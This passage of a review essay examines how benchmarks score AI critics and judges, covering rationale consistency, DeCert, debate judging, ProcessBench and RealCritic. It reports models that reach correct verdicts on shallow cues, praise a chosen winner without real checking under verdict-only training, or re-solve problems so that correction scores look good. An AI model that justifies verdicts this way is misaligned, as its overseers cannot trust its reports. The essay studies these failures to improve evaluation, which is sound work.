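Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, tested many more models by comparing their reasons with those of human experts. The experts' reasons came from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts compare two responses to a request and say which is better and why. The team sampled comparisons from general conversation, code, science and multilingual tasks. GPT-5 split the experts' comments into separate points and dropped vague ones, and the team kept comparisons with three to seven points. The final set has 1,000 comparisons, with an average of 4.37 points each.

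The model under test lists its reasons in order of importance and then picks a response. In the evaluation every model has to give the same number of reasons, for example five. Another language model matches the two lists and scores each match from 0 to 1. Each reason can be used only once, so a single broad remark can't earn credit for several human points. The measure, called rationale consistency, is

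rationale consistency = average over all comparisons of (total match score / number of human points)

One request was for advertisements, limited to 100 characters, about playing a game called "Tips" in advance to relieve stress. The experts preferred response B and made four points. Response A did not name the product, used hashtags that don't belong in an advertisement, and exceeded 100 characters. Response B left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose B, so both had a verdict accuracy of 100% on this item. o3 made three of the experts' four points, for a score of 75%. o3-mini made none of them and scored 0%. It praised B for its emoji, its clear labels, and its statement that its advertisements were "Under 100 Characters", without checking whether they were.

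The pattern held over the whole dataset. Wang and colleagues report that o3-mini picked the preferred response about as often as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Similarly, Gemini 3 Flash did about as well as Gemini 3 Pro on verdicts but much worse on reasons. In terms of the product above, two critics can have the same first factor but very different second factors, and a leaderboard based on verdicts would rank them equally.

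The paper calls this "deceptive alignment", a term that usually refers to a model that behaves well during training in order to pursue other aims later. Nothing in these results suggests such a motive. o3-mini seems instead to have relied on features that often go with the better response.

Even the best of the 19 models scored only about 0.4, but it is hard to know how bad that is because there is no human score to compare it with. Two competent reviewers often object to different things, so the natural comparison would be with a second group of experts who had not seen the first group's comments. The paper's reliability checks show only that the measurement is stable. Changing the model that does the matching barely affected the scores (R² = 0.983), and the ranking of models was similar on 207 creative-writing comparisons annotated by different people (a rank correlation of 0.85).

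### Are human reasons the right standard?

Rationale consistency only rewards reasons that the experts also gave. One of the paper's own examples shows what can get lost. A user claims that "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher. There was no such minister, but there was a Douglas Hurd, and one of the experts commented that the man's first name was really Douglas. GPT-5 dropped that comment from the human list as extraneous. When GPT-5 was itself under test, it faulted one response for turning to another minister, Geoffrey Howe, and overlooking Douglas Hurd. This was a fair point, and it earned nothing because the list no longer contained it. (GPT-5 still scored 100%, since its other reasons covered all three points that remained.)

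The measure also doesn't penalize false reasons. It is a form of recall, so a model that gives three points on the list and two false ones scores the same as a model that gives three points on the list and two true ones that aren't on it. An overseer would find those critiques very different. The number of reasons is also fixed, so a model that gives five can match at most 5/7 (71%) of a seven-point list.

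Still, the human lists seem to contain more than the experts' personal tastes. Wang and colleagues trained models to judge responses, rewarding them either for the verdict alone or for both the verdict and agreement with human reasons. They tested both versions on JudgeBench, a set of hard comparisons in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. Adding the human reasons raised the smaller model's score from 70.0% to 79.1% and the larger model's from 75.7% to 82.0%. If those reasons had been arbitrary, learning to reproduce them should not have improved verdicts on a different test.

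A low rationale consistency score is therefore a warning sign about a model, but it is weak evidence about any single critique. To judge one critique, a reader would have to check whether its unmatched reasons are true.

### What happens when verdicts become the training target

The same experiment shows how a verdict score can become less informative during training. Training on verdicts alone lowered the model's rationale consistency from 0.25 to 0.21 on the main dataset and from 0.24 to 0.17 on creative writing. The reward for correct verdicts was nearly identical throughout training whether or not the model was also rewarded for its reasons, so verdicts alone would not have revealed the decline.

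The model's reasons cited specific evidence less often and included more general remarks, such as that a program "has a logical error", without identifying where. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model often picked a winner first and then praised it. Careful checking takes more work and did not increase the reward.

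Their remedy was to multiply the two rewards:

reward = agreement with human reasons × 1 if the verdict is right, or × 0 if it is wrong

With this reward, rationale consistency rose to 0.37 on the main dataset. Some of that gain comes from the training reward using the same kind of human list as the evaluation. On creative writing, which had different annotators, consistency rose only from 0.24 to 0.25. More impressively, the decline disappeared there.

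Even if correct verdicts on a critique benchmark usually come with sound reasons in one generation of models, they may not in the next. If developers train critics on right-or-wrong verdicts, which are the easiest signal to collect, verdict scores can rise while the critiques get worse.

### Judging reasons without a human list

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, object to using reference explanations at all, because a valid reason can differ from the reference, and a reason that resembles it can still rest on an unsupported claim. Their method, DeCert, assesses whether the stated reasons would justify the verdict and gives three scores between 0 and 1.

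- Soundness measures whether the claims are supported by the evidence and follow from one another. A conclusion scores no higher than the weakest claim it depends on.
- Coverage measures whether the reasons deal with the issues that matter. A language model lists those issues beforehand, without seeing the reasons or the verdict.
- Decision support measures whether the claims that hold up are enough to settle the verdict.

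A judge's stated reasons can be true without justifying its verdict. Suppose a judge prefers response A, and accuracy has a weight of 0.6 and clarity 0.4. Each criterion is scored from −1 (B is far better) to +1 (A is far better). The judge's verified claims show that A leads on accuracy by at least 0.5, but they don't cover clarity, which could be as low as −1. In the worst case the total is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.1, which favours B, so the stated reasons do not yet justify the verdict. If the judge had shown that the two responses were equally clear, the worst case would be +0.3 and the verdict would be justified, so missing evidence should not be treated as evidence of a tie.

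The overall quality score is the cube root of the product of the soundness, decision support and coverage scores. Reasons that score 0.9 on the first two but only 0.1 on coverage get 0.43, whereas a simple average would give 0.63. The overall score is stricter about invented claims than rationale consistency is, because such claims lower the soundness score.

The team used DeCert to build training data, including about 3,000 pairs of judgments in which both verdicts were correct but one had clearly better reasons by DeCert's measure. Scoring only the verdicts would have rated both judgments in each pair equally. On JudgeBench, where an item counted as correct only if the model chose the better response in both orders, a model based on Qwen3-8B scored 52.0% after training with DeCert, against 48.3% for one trained on verdicts from the same source data. On RM-Bench, another set of comparisons,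 the scores were 76.2% and 73.5%. These gains are modest, but they are in the same direction as those of Wang and colleagues and were achieved without human-supplied reasons.

DeCert still needs a standard, however. Its list of important issues is a kind of reference, written by a language model instead of a person, and a valid point that isn't on the list adds nothing to coverage. Other language models extract and check the claims. If those models miss the same errors as the judge, bad reasons could still score well.

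### Right verdicts without any checking

A judge can also reach the right verdict with no real reason of its own. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of models, in which a strong model answered programming and logic problems and a weaker model judged whether each answer was correct. In some versions, the judge saw only the answer, or the answer and the strong model's defence of it. In others, it also saw the strong model's critique of the answer.

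Claude Opus then read samples of the judges' responses and coded how each judge had reached its verdict. A judge got credit for checking if it did its own work, such as tracing the program, constructing a counterexample or solving the problem. It got no credit if it only restated another model's claim or went along with the others because they agreed. The table gives the share of *correct* verdicts in which the judge had done its own checking.

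| Judge | No critique | With a critique |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 67–82% | 16–31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61–67% | 25–53% |
| The other three judges | 78–100% | 91–100% |

For gpt-oss-20B the share fell by 51 points, whether the models argued at length or gave only opening statements, but its verdict score hardly changed. Its macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers) was 0.78 to 0.79 without a critique and 0.77 to 0.79 with one. Someone who saw only those scores would conclude that the critique had made no difference, even though it had changed how the judge worked.

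When a judge trusts a critic without checking, the judge's score partly measures the critic's ability, and it might fall sharply if the critic were replaced with a worse or dishonest one. Such trust can still be reasonable, and people often place it in specialists. Correct verdicts were also fairly easy to reach in that pairing, because a judge that approved every program would have been right 68% of the time.

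No person checked Claude's labels, and each figure comes from 51 to 89 responses, so the margin of error is about 10 to 13 points either way. But the drop for gpt-oss-20B is far too large for sampling error to explain. Apparent checking can also be misleading. One judge retraced the examples from the problem statement and one trivial case, filled its response with ticks, and then approved a program that passed only 4 of its 10 tests.

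In pilot debates on mathematics, one solution to a problem about sequences claimed, without adequate proof, that a straight-line sequence gave the maximum. The rest of the solution depended on this claim, but the critic accepted it without testing it and went on to the arithmetic. The critic's approval was still correct because the final answer was right. Elasky and colleagues kept mathematics problems graded by final answer out of their main experiments because of cases like this.

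### Where the verdict is enough

Designers have good reasons to keep scoring verdicts. The most obvious is the cost of human annotation, which Lin and colleagues cited. Annotators on *PRIMEAPE* took an average of 12 minutes per pair of responses and earned $25 an hour, or about $5 per pair and $11,000 for the whole benchmark, not counting the cost of reviewing their work. Checking a verdict against a stored label costs almost nothing, and anyone who runs the check gets the same result.

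Across the 19 models that Wang and colleagues tested, those with higher verdict accuracy generally had higher rationale consistency, with o3-mini a notable exception. Verdict accuracy will usually rank a strong model above a weak one. It is least reliable for models with similar scores, where people most want a benchmark's help in choosing.

Reasons cannot replace verdicts either. When the same team rewarded a model only for its reasons, the model learned to give verdicts inconsistent with them. A critique that accurately lists a solution's errors and then approves the solution is useless to anyone who acts on the verdict.

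Some applications use only the verdict. A developer might generate a thousand solutions and keep those a critic approves, or use the verdict as a training reward. If the approved solutions are correct, the critic's bad reasons for approving some of them don't affect the result. The relevant measure for filtering is the share of items on which the judge accepts a wrong answer. In one of Elasky and colleagues' pairings, adding a critic reduced this share from 16.0% to 8.7%.

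Correct verdicts are enough to justify using a critic for filtering only if the new items resemble the test items. A critic that has learned to favour clear labels and emoji will filter well only as long as good answers have them. If its verdicts become the reward for another model, that model may learn to add labels and emoji to bad answers. A critic that succeeds because one verdict is nearly always right will also filter well only while that remains true. In *PRIMEAPE*, people judged 94.6% of pairs to be tied on safety, so a correct safety verdict is almost no evidence that the judge considered safety.

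When people will read the critique, the verdict score is still useful as an upper limit on the share of answers a critic has criticised well, provided that the labels are right. This is because a critique with a wrong verdict has failed at its main task. For Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the limit was 81.3%, and the students' ratings put the actual share at 55.3%.

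## Finding an error and explaining it

A critic that explains an error badly may still have noticed that something was wrong. Noticing a flaw, identifying the step where it occurs and explaining what is wrong with that step are separate abilities, and people can also have one without another. Saunders and colleagues point out that someone can tell cats from dogs at a glance and still struggle to explain why a particular photo of a cat doesn't show a dog.

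### The gap between sensing a flaw and stating it

Saunders and colleagues had models choose between two answers, as described earlier, to measure how much of what a model can detect is missing from its critiques. They trained each of five OpenAI models to answer questions, judge whether an answer contained a flaw, and write critiques. Because one model learned all three tasks, any information it used to judge an answer should also have been available when it wrote a critique.

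The team calculated the model's own estimate that an answer was flawed as follows:

flaw estimate = P("Yes") / (P("Yes") + P("No"))

where "Yes" and "No" are the model's possible replies when asked whether the answer has any flaws. For the rival method, which relied on ratings of critiques, the model had to criticise every answer, even a perfect one. The gap is the amount by which the flaw estimates choose better answers than the critiques do, so a positive gap suggests that the model leaves some flaws unstated.

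The team found a positive gap on 3-SAT as well as on summaries. 3-SAT is a logic puzzle with a list of clauses that each contain three conditions. The solver has to set the variables to true or false so that every clause has at least one condition met, and a valid critique names a clause that fails. The gap was negative on alphabetical sorting, addition and reading comprehension.

On these tasks a program checked the critiques, which gave the critique method outside help, so the negative results probably don't mean that models can state more errors than they notice. Suppose a model is given two sums, one right and one wrong, and can name the wrong digit 60% of the time. The program rejects any critique of the right sum, so the method chooses correctly in those 60% of cases and in half of the rest by luck, for a total of 80%. The model could achieve this without knowing which of its critiques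 were true.

The positive gaps appeared despite this help. On summaries, the model may have been recognising labelers' writing styles, but that can't explain the 3-SAT result. Bad luck with a single critique doesn't fully explain the gaps either, since people's choices improved when they saw eight critiques of each summary but still seemed to fall short of the model's own estimates.

OpenAI summarised the work by saying that "models are better at discriminating than at critiquing their own answers". This is too general, since it holds for only two of the five tasks.

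No one seems to have published a repeat of this measurement on later models, so it is unclear whether the gap has closed. The closest later studies test whether models point out flaws in questions. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) tested 15 models on problems with flawed premises. Most relied heavily on explicit prompts to detect the flaws, and some spotted flaws without articulating them. *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) examined 646 cases in which GPT-4 called a question faulty when asked directly, but did not mention the fault when told to answer the question. The direct prompt also asked GPT-4 to explain the fault, so its main failure was that it didn't volunteer what it had noticed. An overseer can get around that by asking, but it is a harder problem if the model can't explain the flaw even when asked.

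### How ProcessBench scores location

*PROCESSBENCH* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) requires the critic to give the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if every step is sound. It has 3,400 solutions by twelve Qwen and LLaMA models to problems from GSM8K and the harder MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Some models write many short paragraphs and others a few long ones, so the team had a language model divide all the solutions into steps of similar scope.

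One ProcessBench problem is to find the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, but then uses the identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign, and ends up with cos 28°. The right answer is 152. ProcessBench counts steps from 0, so the label is 2 for the third step, where the false identity appears.

The ProcessBench annotation guide describes four kinds of error. Mathematical errors are wrong calculations or misapplied formulas, logical errors are invalid deductions or unwarranted assumptions, conceptual errors are misunderstandings of the ideas involved, and completeness errors are missing conditions or justifications. The annotators did not record which kind they had found, because Zheng and colleagues considered classifying the errors intractable. A reader therefore can't tell from a ProcessBench score whether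 a critic catches arithmetic errors but misses invalid deductions.

Only the first error counts because annotators could disagree about whether later steps are correct. If a solution derives x = 2 when x is really 3, the next steps may apply valid algebra to the wrong number. Stopping at the first error avoids this disagreement, but a critic gets no credit for finding a second, unrelated mistake.

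The score is the balanced F1 described earlier, except that a critic gets credit for a flawed solution only if it names the labelled step. The re-solver would now score 0 because it never names a step. The careful reader and the misdescriber would still score 82.

ProcessBench scores also depend on how many attempts a critic gets. Zheng and colleagues reported 71.5 for the open model QwQ-32B-Preview, using a vote over eight attempts, and 61.9 for GPT-4o, which had only one. They concluded that the two were competitive. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) lists QwQ at 50.9 without voting, and at 82.4 when it examined each step separately and voted. The same problem applies to newer models.

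Models may also be worse at critiquing their own work. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025), DeepSeek-R1's score was 36% lower on its own outputs than on other models' outputs. A good score on other models' solutions is therefore weak evidence that a model can check its own work.

### The right step for the wrong reason

Real critics can behave like the misdescriber. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, present SCRIT, a method for training critics, and show several cases where the critic picks the labelled step without understanding the mistake. In a problem about counting handshakes, the critic correctly named step 2 but got the graph theory wrong, and its corrected solution gave 22 handshakes instead of 12. In another case, it picked the right step of a geometric series calculation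 but then got the sum wrong. The paper doesn't report how often this happens.

Tang and colleagues responded by changing the ProcessBench rules. To get credit for a flawed solution, a critic must also supply a correction that leads to a valid solution. They also relaxed the location requirement to accept a step next to the labelled one. The table compares F1 scores under both sets of rules.

| Problem set | o1-mini, original rules | o1-mini, SCRIT rules | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, original rules | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, SCRIT rules |
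|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 93.2 | 88.0 | 76.2 | 68.9 |
| MATH | 88.9 | 81.1 | 61.8 | 50.9 |
| OlympiadBench | 87.2 | 53.0 | 54.6 | 25.5 |
| Omni-MATH | 82.4 | 38.6 | 52.2 | 20.0 |
| Average | 87.9 | 65.2 | 61.2 | 41.3 |

The two teams used different prompts, so the new rules may not account for the whole drop. o1-mini lost only 5 points on school mathematics but 44 on Omni-MATH, which has Olympiad-level problems. This suggests that the rest of the drop is not the share of located errors that the critics misunderstood. A critic can explain exactly why a step in an Olympiad solution is invalid and still be unable to finish the problem, and the SCRIT rules score that critic the same as one that did not understand the error.

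A critic might also misread the faulty step but still reach the right answer by discarding it and using its own method. SCRIT instructs the critic to keep the original approach up to the error, which makes this harder but doesn't rule it out. A working correction is reasonable evidence of understanding on easy problems, but on hard ones it also depends on whether the critic can solve the problem.

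### Do experts agree on where the error is?

Tang and colleagues accepted steps next to the labelled one because they found many labels debatable. In one solution about remainders, step 3 identifies a false pattern and step 4 applies it, and they thought either could count as the error.

ProcessBench's annotators had doctoral-level mathematical expertise and could see a reference solution, but they often disagreed as well. Three of them labelled each solution. If they differed, the team added a fourth and then a fifth until three gave the same label. The table shows how often the first three agreed on the solutions that stayed in the benchmark.

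| Problem set | Solutions with an error | Sound solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 80.1% |

Even these figures are too high, because the team discarded about 30% of all solutions, mostly when annotators couldn't agree. The first three annotators agreed on about 66% of the remaining solutions, or only about 46% of the original set.

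Discarding the disputed cases makes the labels more trustworthy, and o1-mini could hardly have scored 82.4 on Omni-MATH if the labels were close to arbitrary. But discarding them also restricts the test to errors that experts can agree on, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the discarded problems may have been especially hard.

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, report agreement before any such filtering. They study how access to the correct answer affects critics of physics solutions, and needed labels for the first false step. In a pilot, six annotators read 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 85.9% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43.4% on the exact step. Counting neighbouring steps as agreement raised this to 64.3%. Annotators also sorted errors by type, but 74.5% of those judgements fell into two categories,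 so the team dropped the question.

The pilot was small, but the main study had a similar result. Physicists labelled 174 solutions. Separately, two language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, debated each solution until Claude gave a final label. When both the physicists and the models named a step, they named the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% if steps were picked at random. The lead author then settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label.

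Locating an error is worth testing, but the correct location is not always clear-cut. If two competent readers name the same step only half the time, a critic as good as either of them would score about 50% against the other's labels. A benchmark that reports location scores should also report how well a human expert does against the same labels. Otherwise readers can't tell whether 50% is a poor score or close to the best possible.

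Some of the disagreement is about what counts as an error. In ProcessBench, a missing justification can count as one, whereas Yeadon and colleagues count an unsupported but plausible claim as an error only if it is false. If a solution makes a true claim without proof in step 3 and miscalculates in step 6, the label could be 3 under the first definition and would be 6 under the second, so the same critique could be correct on one benchmark and wrong on the other. The largest source of argument in the physics pilot was exploratory reasoning, where a model tries an approach and abandons it. The team decided that exploring is not an error, but that a false claim made along the way is.

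Accepting neighbouring steps doesn't solve the problem, because it also makes guessing easier. In a five-step solution where the error is equally likely to be anywhere, a random guess names the exact step 20% of the time and lands within one step 52% of the time. Yeadon and colleagues tested this with eight critics that had not seen the correct answer. Accepting neighbouring steps raised the critics' average location score by 11.1 points and the score expected from chance by 13.6 points. After a correction for chance, the strict and lenient scores were almost identical. SCRIT's more lenient location rule may be fairer to individual critiques, but its scores need to be compared with a higher chance baseline.

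Ambiguous labels don't explain all of the critics' failures. On the 19 solutions where the physicists, the language models and the final label all named the same step, the eight critics found that step only 38.2% of the time on average, compared with 26.1% on all flawed solutions.

### What a score for explanations has to handle

A benchmark can reward the wrong critique even when its location label is correct. Yeadon and colleagues' annotation guide describes a solution with two unrelated errors. Step 2 has a body falling from a height of 2R instead of the R given in the problem, and step 7 uses a wrong displacement that determines the final number. The label is step 2 because that error comes first. The four critiques below are invented.

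| Critique | Names the labelled step | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| "Step 2 uses a height of 2R, but the problem gives R." | Yes | Yes |
| "Step 7 uses the wrong displacement, which spoils the answer." | No | Yes |
| "Step 2 should have included air resistance." | Yes | No |
| "Step 1 does not define its symbols." | No | Yes, but it hardly matters |

Location matching gives credit to the first and third critiques. An overseer would get most from the second, which scores nothing.

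To handle solutions with several true errors, designers would have to list every independent error and give credit for each. They would also need to mark which errors affect the conclusion, or a critic could collect points for small slips while missing the one that makes a difference to the result. Saunders and colleagues made a sensible start by having labelers grade flaws from minor to critical.

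Grading doesn't get rid of trivial objections, though. Saunders and colleagues concede that some of the flaws their assisted labelers reported were nit-picky. Labelers also agreed only about 75% of the time on which of two critiques was more helpful, no more often than they agreed on which of two answers was better. The case for critiques depends on their being easier to judge than the answers themselves, and this result doesn't support that assumption. Some of the disagreement may be a matter of taste, since two critiques can both be true and useful.

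Benchmarks should penalise invented errors separately. ProcessBench penalises a critic for objecting to a sound solution, but on a flawed one it checks only the step number, so a critic can name the right step and add false accusations without lowering its score. In the main experiment by Yeadon's team, critics given a wrong answer presented as correct often found fault with sound steps. Lan and colleagues found that when whole critiques were rated, those with missing or inaccurate points usually got lower ratings. But a single rating can't show whether a critic overlooked a real error or invented one, so designers should report false accusations separately here too.

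A scorer also has to recognise a valid explanation however it is worded. This is easy on 3-SAT, because a program can test whether the named clause fails. It can accept any clause that fails, so it handles solutions with several errors and rejects invented ones. Few real tasks allow this kind of check. For the coin problem from earlier, suppose the reference explanation reads "The solution wrongly counts the outcomes with exactly two heads." A critic that writes "HHT, HTH and THH don't belong in the total" makes the same point in different words. A critic that writes "The solution wrongly counts the outcomes with exactly one head" is wrong, though its wording nearly matches the reference. Designers who use a language model as a grader could test it on pairs like this before relying on its scores.

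## Whether critique scores measure more than problem-solving ability

A critic can reach the right verdict on a problem by solving it, so the best solvers may also get the best critique scores. If models ranked in the same order and by similar margins on both tasks, a critique benchmark would add nothing to a cheaper solving test. Some correlation is harmless, because critique depends partly on solving. Discriminant validity depends on how much critique scores still vary after controlling for solving ability, and on whether that remaining variation is related to critique.

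### Solving, judging and correcting in 2024

Lin and colleagues tested 15 models, all now long out of date, on solving the questions in their benchmark, judging other models' answers and correcting those answers. They describe the relationship between solving and critique as linear, and that between solving and correction as not prominent. Correlations calculated from their published scores don't support this contrast.

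| Compared with share of questions solved | Correlation | Correlation without GPT-4 | Rise per extra point of solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique (F1) | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Correction (accuracy) | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.52 |

Correction scores rise only about half a point for each extra point on problem-solving, which may be why the relationship looked weak. But the models lie closer to the trend line for correction than to the steeper one for critique, so correction scores were the better proxy for problem-solving ability. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to improve a critique benchmark by scoring corrections.

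A correlation of 0.80 means solving accounts for about 0.80² = 64% of the variation in critique scores. Critique ability accounts for only part of the other 36%. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, solved 45.23% of the questions, close to Mistral-7b's 47.37%, but its critique F1 was 25.78 against Mistral's 55.70. Lin and colleagues take this as a reason to test the two abilities separately, and suggest that Phi-2's textbook-style training left it weak at critique. Phi-2 may also have objected too rarely, which lowers F1 even when the objections are sound.

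Measurement error works in the other direction, because noisy tests make two abilities look more distinct than they are. The standard correction is

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

where a perfectly repeatable test has a reliability of 1. If both tests had a reliability of 0.8, the corrected correlation would be 0.80 / 0.80 = 1, and solving and critique would be indistinguishable. At 0.95 it would be 0.84. So the observed figure can't settle the question without reliability estimates.

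Lin and colleagues also checked which individual questions each model got right in each task. Every model judged some answers correctly on questions that it could neither solve nor correct. Lin and colleagues interpret this as knowledge that the model doesn't express elsewhere, but random guessing would get half of those verdicts right. It is more informative that, on some questions, a model gave the right answer when solving and when correcting, but misjudged the answer it was shown. A model that competently re-solved the question would have noticed whether its answer matched the one shown. These models therefore weren't simply re-solving, but they also did worse on these questions than if they had been.

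### Does reasoning ability carry over?

Yang, Chen and colleagues (*DeepCritic*, 2025) conclude that better reasoning makes a model a better critic. They tested critics on six sets of mathematics solutions, including the four in ProcessBench, and used ProcessBench's scoring rules. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on the reasoning of a larger one, averaged 63.4, compared with 34.1 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

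The same results table contains a counterexample. Alibaba's specialised mathematics models scored lower on critique than its general models, at 20.0 against 34.1 for the 7B versions and 47.9 against 54.6 for the 72B versions. Yet in tests by Tang and colleagues, the 72B mathematics model solved more problems than the general model, averaging 67.6% against 64.0%.

Only some kinds of reasoning training seem to improve critique. Models like DeepSeek-R1 may learn to backtrack and check their own steps, which is close to critique, while a model trained mainly to produce solutions gets less practice at it. The mathematics models may also be bad at following unfamiliar instructions. In either case, ranking the two larger Qwen models by their solving scores would have put them in the wrong order as critics.

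Training a model for critique is a more direct way to separate critique from problem-solving. Yang and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average critique score from 34.1 to 54.1 by training it on about 4,500 detailed critiques, and then to 67.1 with reinforcement learning. If the model solved no more problems after training, this would be strong evidence that the benchmarks measure something other than problem-solving. Their main results include only critique scores, so some of the gain could come from improvement in mathematics.

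### Scoring the corrected answer

Tang and colleagues designed *RealCritic* to score the corrected answer rather than the verdict, because their human study found bad critiques with correct verdicts. They reason that a good critique should lead to a better solution. The critic receives a question and a solution, then writes a critique and a correction in one reply. Its score, called correction accuracy, is the share of items whose corrected answer is right. The critique itself isn't scored.

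The 2,093 solutions are almost evenly balanced, with 1,044 right and 1,049 wrong. That makes the score roughly

score = ½ × share of right answers kept + ½ × share of wrong answers repaired

A critic that approves everything and changes nothing keeps all the right answers, repairs none of the wrong ones and earns 50%.

There are five mathematics tasks and three sets of multiple-choice science questions (ARC, GPQA and MMLU-STEM, which range from school to graduate level). Each table cell gives the percentage of problems the model solved from scratch, followed by its score for correcting other models' solutions.

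| Task | LLaMA-3.1-70B | Mistral Large | Qwen2.5-Math-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 88.6 / 82.5 | 86.7 / 84.8 | 94.3 / 72.6 | 94.3 / 84.8 | 92.4 / 82.1 | 68.1 / 85.2 |
| GSM8K | 93.4 / 88.6 | 94.5 / 90.8 | 95.6 / 86.4 | 96.7 / 88.6 | 94.9 / 84.6 | 89.0 / 93.8 |
| MATH | 65.3 / 64.9 | 70.1 / 69.0 | 86.9 / 73.1 | 82.5 / 71.6 | 76.5 / 68.3 | 81.3 / 85.1 |
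| College Math | 40.1 / 49.1 | 41.6 / 50.9 | 45.2 / 52.0 | 46.2 / 51.3 | 41.6 / 49.8 | 20.1 / 52.7 |
| Minerva Math | 33.7 / 42.1 | 35.6 / 49.4 | 42.1 / 50.2 | 37.9 / 47.1 | 33.0 / 43.3 | 28.4 / 49.8 |
| GPQA | 32.6 / 35.3 | 41.1 / 40.5 | 42.6 / 43.7 | 38.9 / 26.8 | 34.2 / 30.5 | 56.3 / 44.7 |
| MMLU-STEM | 63.0 / 42.8 | 66.8 / 53.8 | 86.3 / 38.0 | 70.9 / 41.4 | 59.9 / 37.0 | 81.8 / 56.5 |
| OlympiadBench | 31.1 / 40.8 | 34.5 / 48.7 | 47.6 / 53.9 | 44.2 / 46.1 | 36.3 / 45.3 | 49.4 / 57.3 |
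| Average | 56.0 / 55.8 | 58.9 / 61.0 | 67.6 / 58.7 | 64.0 / 57.2 | 58.6 / 55.1 | 59.3 / 65.6 |

In 21 of the 48 cells, the critic would have scored higher by changing nothing. Four of the six models also scored lower on average when correcting solutions than when solving from scratch, though LLaMA's average was only 0.2 points lower.

The averages provide little evidence of discriminant validity. The correlation between solving and correcting across the six models is only 0.03, but with so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.80 to 0.82, too wide to rule out a strong correlation in either direction.

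The correlation across models depends heavily on one model's odd results. o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, solved the most OlympiadBench problems but only 20.1% of College Math, about half as many as the next weakest model. After it reviewed its own answers, its score rose to 44.1% on College Math, from 68.1% to 87.5% on ARC, and from 28.4% to 41.0% on Minerva Math. The scoring program may have failed to recognise some of o1-mini's original answers. Using the reviewed scores for those three tasks raises the correlation from 0.03 to 0.54.

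Tang and colleagues conclude that the other models solve problems about as well as o1-mini but are clearly worse at critique. That would be good evidence that critique is a separate ability if o1-mini's solving average were trustworthy. With the three substitutions, that average would be 66.3 instead of 59.3, second only to the Qwen mathematics model's.

The MMLU-STEM results are also hard to interpret. Qwen2.5-Math-72B solved 86.3% of the questions but scored 38.0 for corrections. Tang and colleagues suggest that critique is harder in subjects that need specialised expertise, but this model presumably has that expertise. The prompt introduces every item as a "math problem", even in the multiple-choice sets, so the format may have confused the models. Campbell and Fiske warned that scores can differ because of the testing method rather than the trait being tested, and this drop could easily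 be an example.

Comparing averages across tasks instead gives a correlation of 0.85. This shows that tasks that are hard for models to solve also tend to be hard for them to correct, but not that models that are good at solving are good at critiquing.

### Why the correction score invites re-solving

Because the same model writes the critique and the correction, a model that solves the problem again from scratch gets full marks whenever its answer is right, even if its critique is worthless.

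Tang and colleagues recognise the danger and, as in SCRIT, use a prompt instructing the critic to keep the original steps up to the error. They also wrote a check that uses another model to detect critics that solve the problem before criticising, or that name an error and then bypass it with their own solution. Experts found that 98% of 100 sampled critiques followed the required format, so the team left the check out of the scoring pipeline.

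With a sample of 100, up to about 7% of critiques could still break the rules, which is tolerable. The larger problem is that the check covers only what the critic wrote. o1-mini reasons before it writes its visible reply, so it could find the answer first and then write a critique that leads to it, which would pass the check.

Results for the two large Qwen models suggest that the scoring method favours models that are good at solving problems. On OlympiadBench problems in *RealCritic*, the mathematics model scored 53.9 and the general model 46.1. When Yang and colleagues tested the same models on finding the first error in ProcessBench's OlympiadBench solutions, the mathematics model scored 28.6 and the general model 41.9. The solutions and prompts differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it is what one would expect if correction scores depended on solving ability and location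 scores on reading ability.

Critique scores can still reflect problem-solving ability when a different model revises the answer. Yang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solve 500 problems from MATH, then revise its answers using critiques from other models. Its initial accuracy was 74.0%, which rose to 77.2% with critiques from the team's own trained critic and to 80.0% with critiques from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Yet the DeepSeek model was worse at finding the first error, scoring 63.4 against the trained critic's 67.1. Its critiques often continued past the first error, despite instructions to stop there, and gave the correct answer. The team labelled the DeepSeek model's results "answer leakage" and reported them separately.

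Designers could measure the leak by running the revision twice, once with the full critique and once with only the critic's final answer:

value added by the critique = accuracy with full critique − accuracy with the answer alone

A critic that only re-solves the problems would score about zero, no matter how many it solved. The measure would still miss critiques that help people but not the revising model, and it would need enough items to detect a difference that might be small.

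### Proofs with no answer to match

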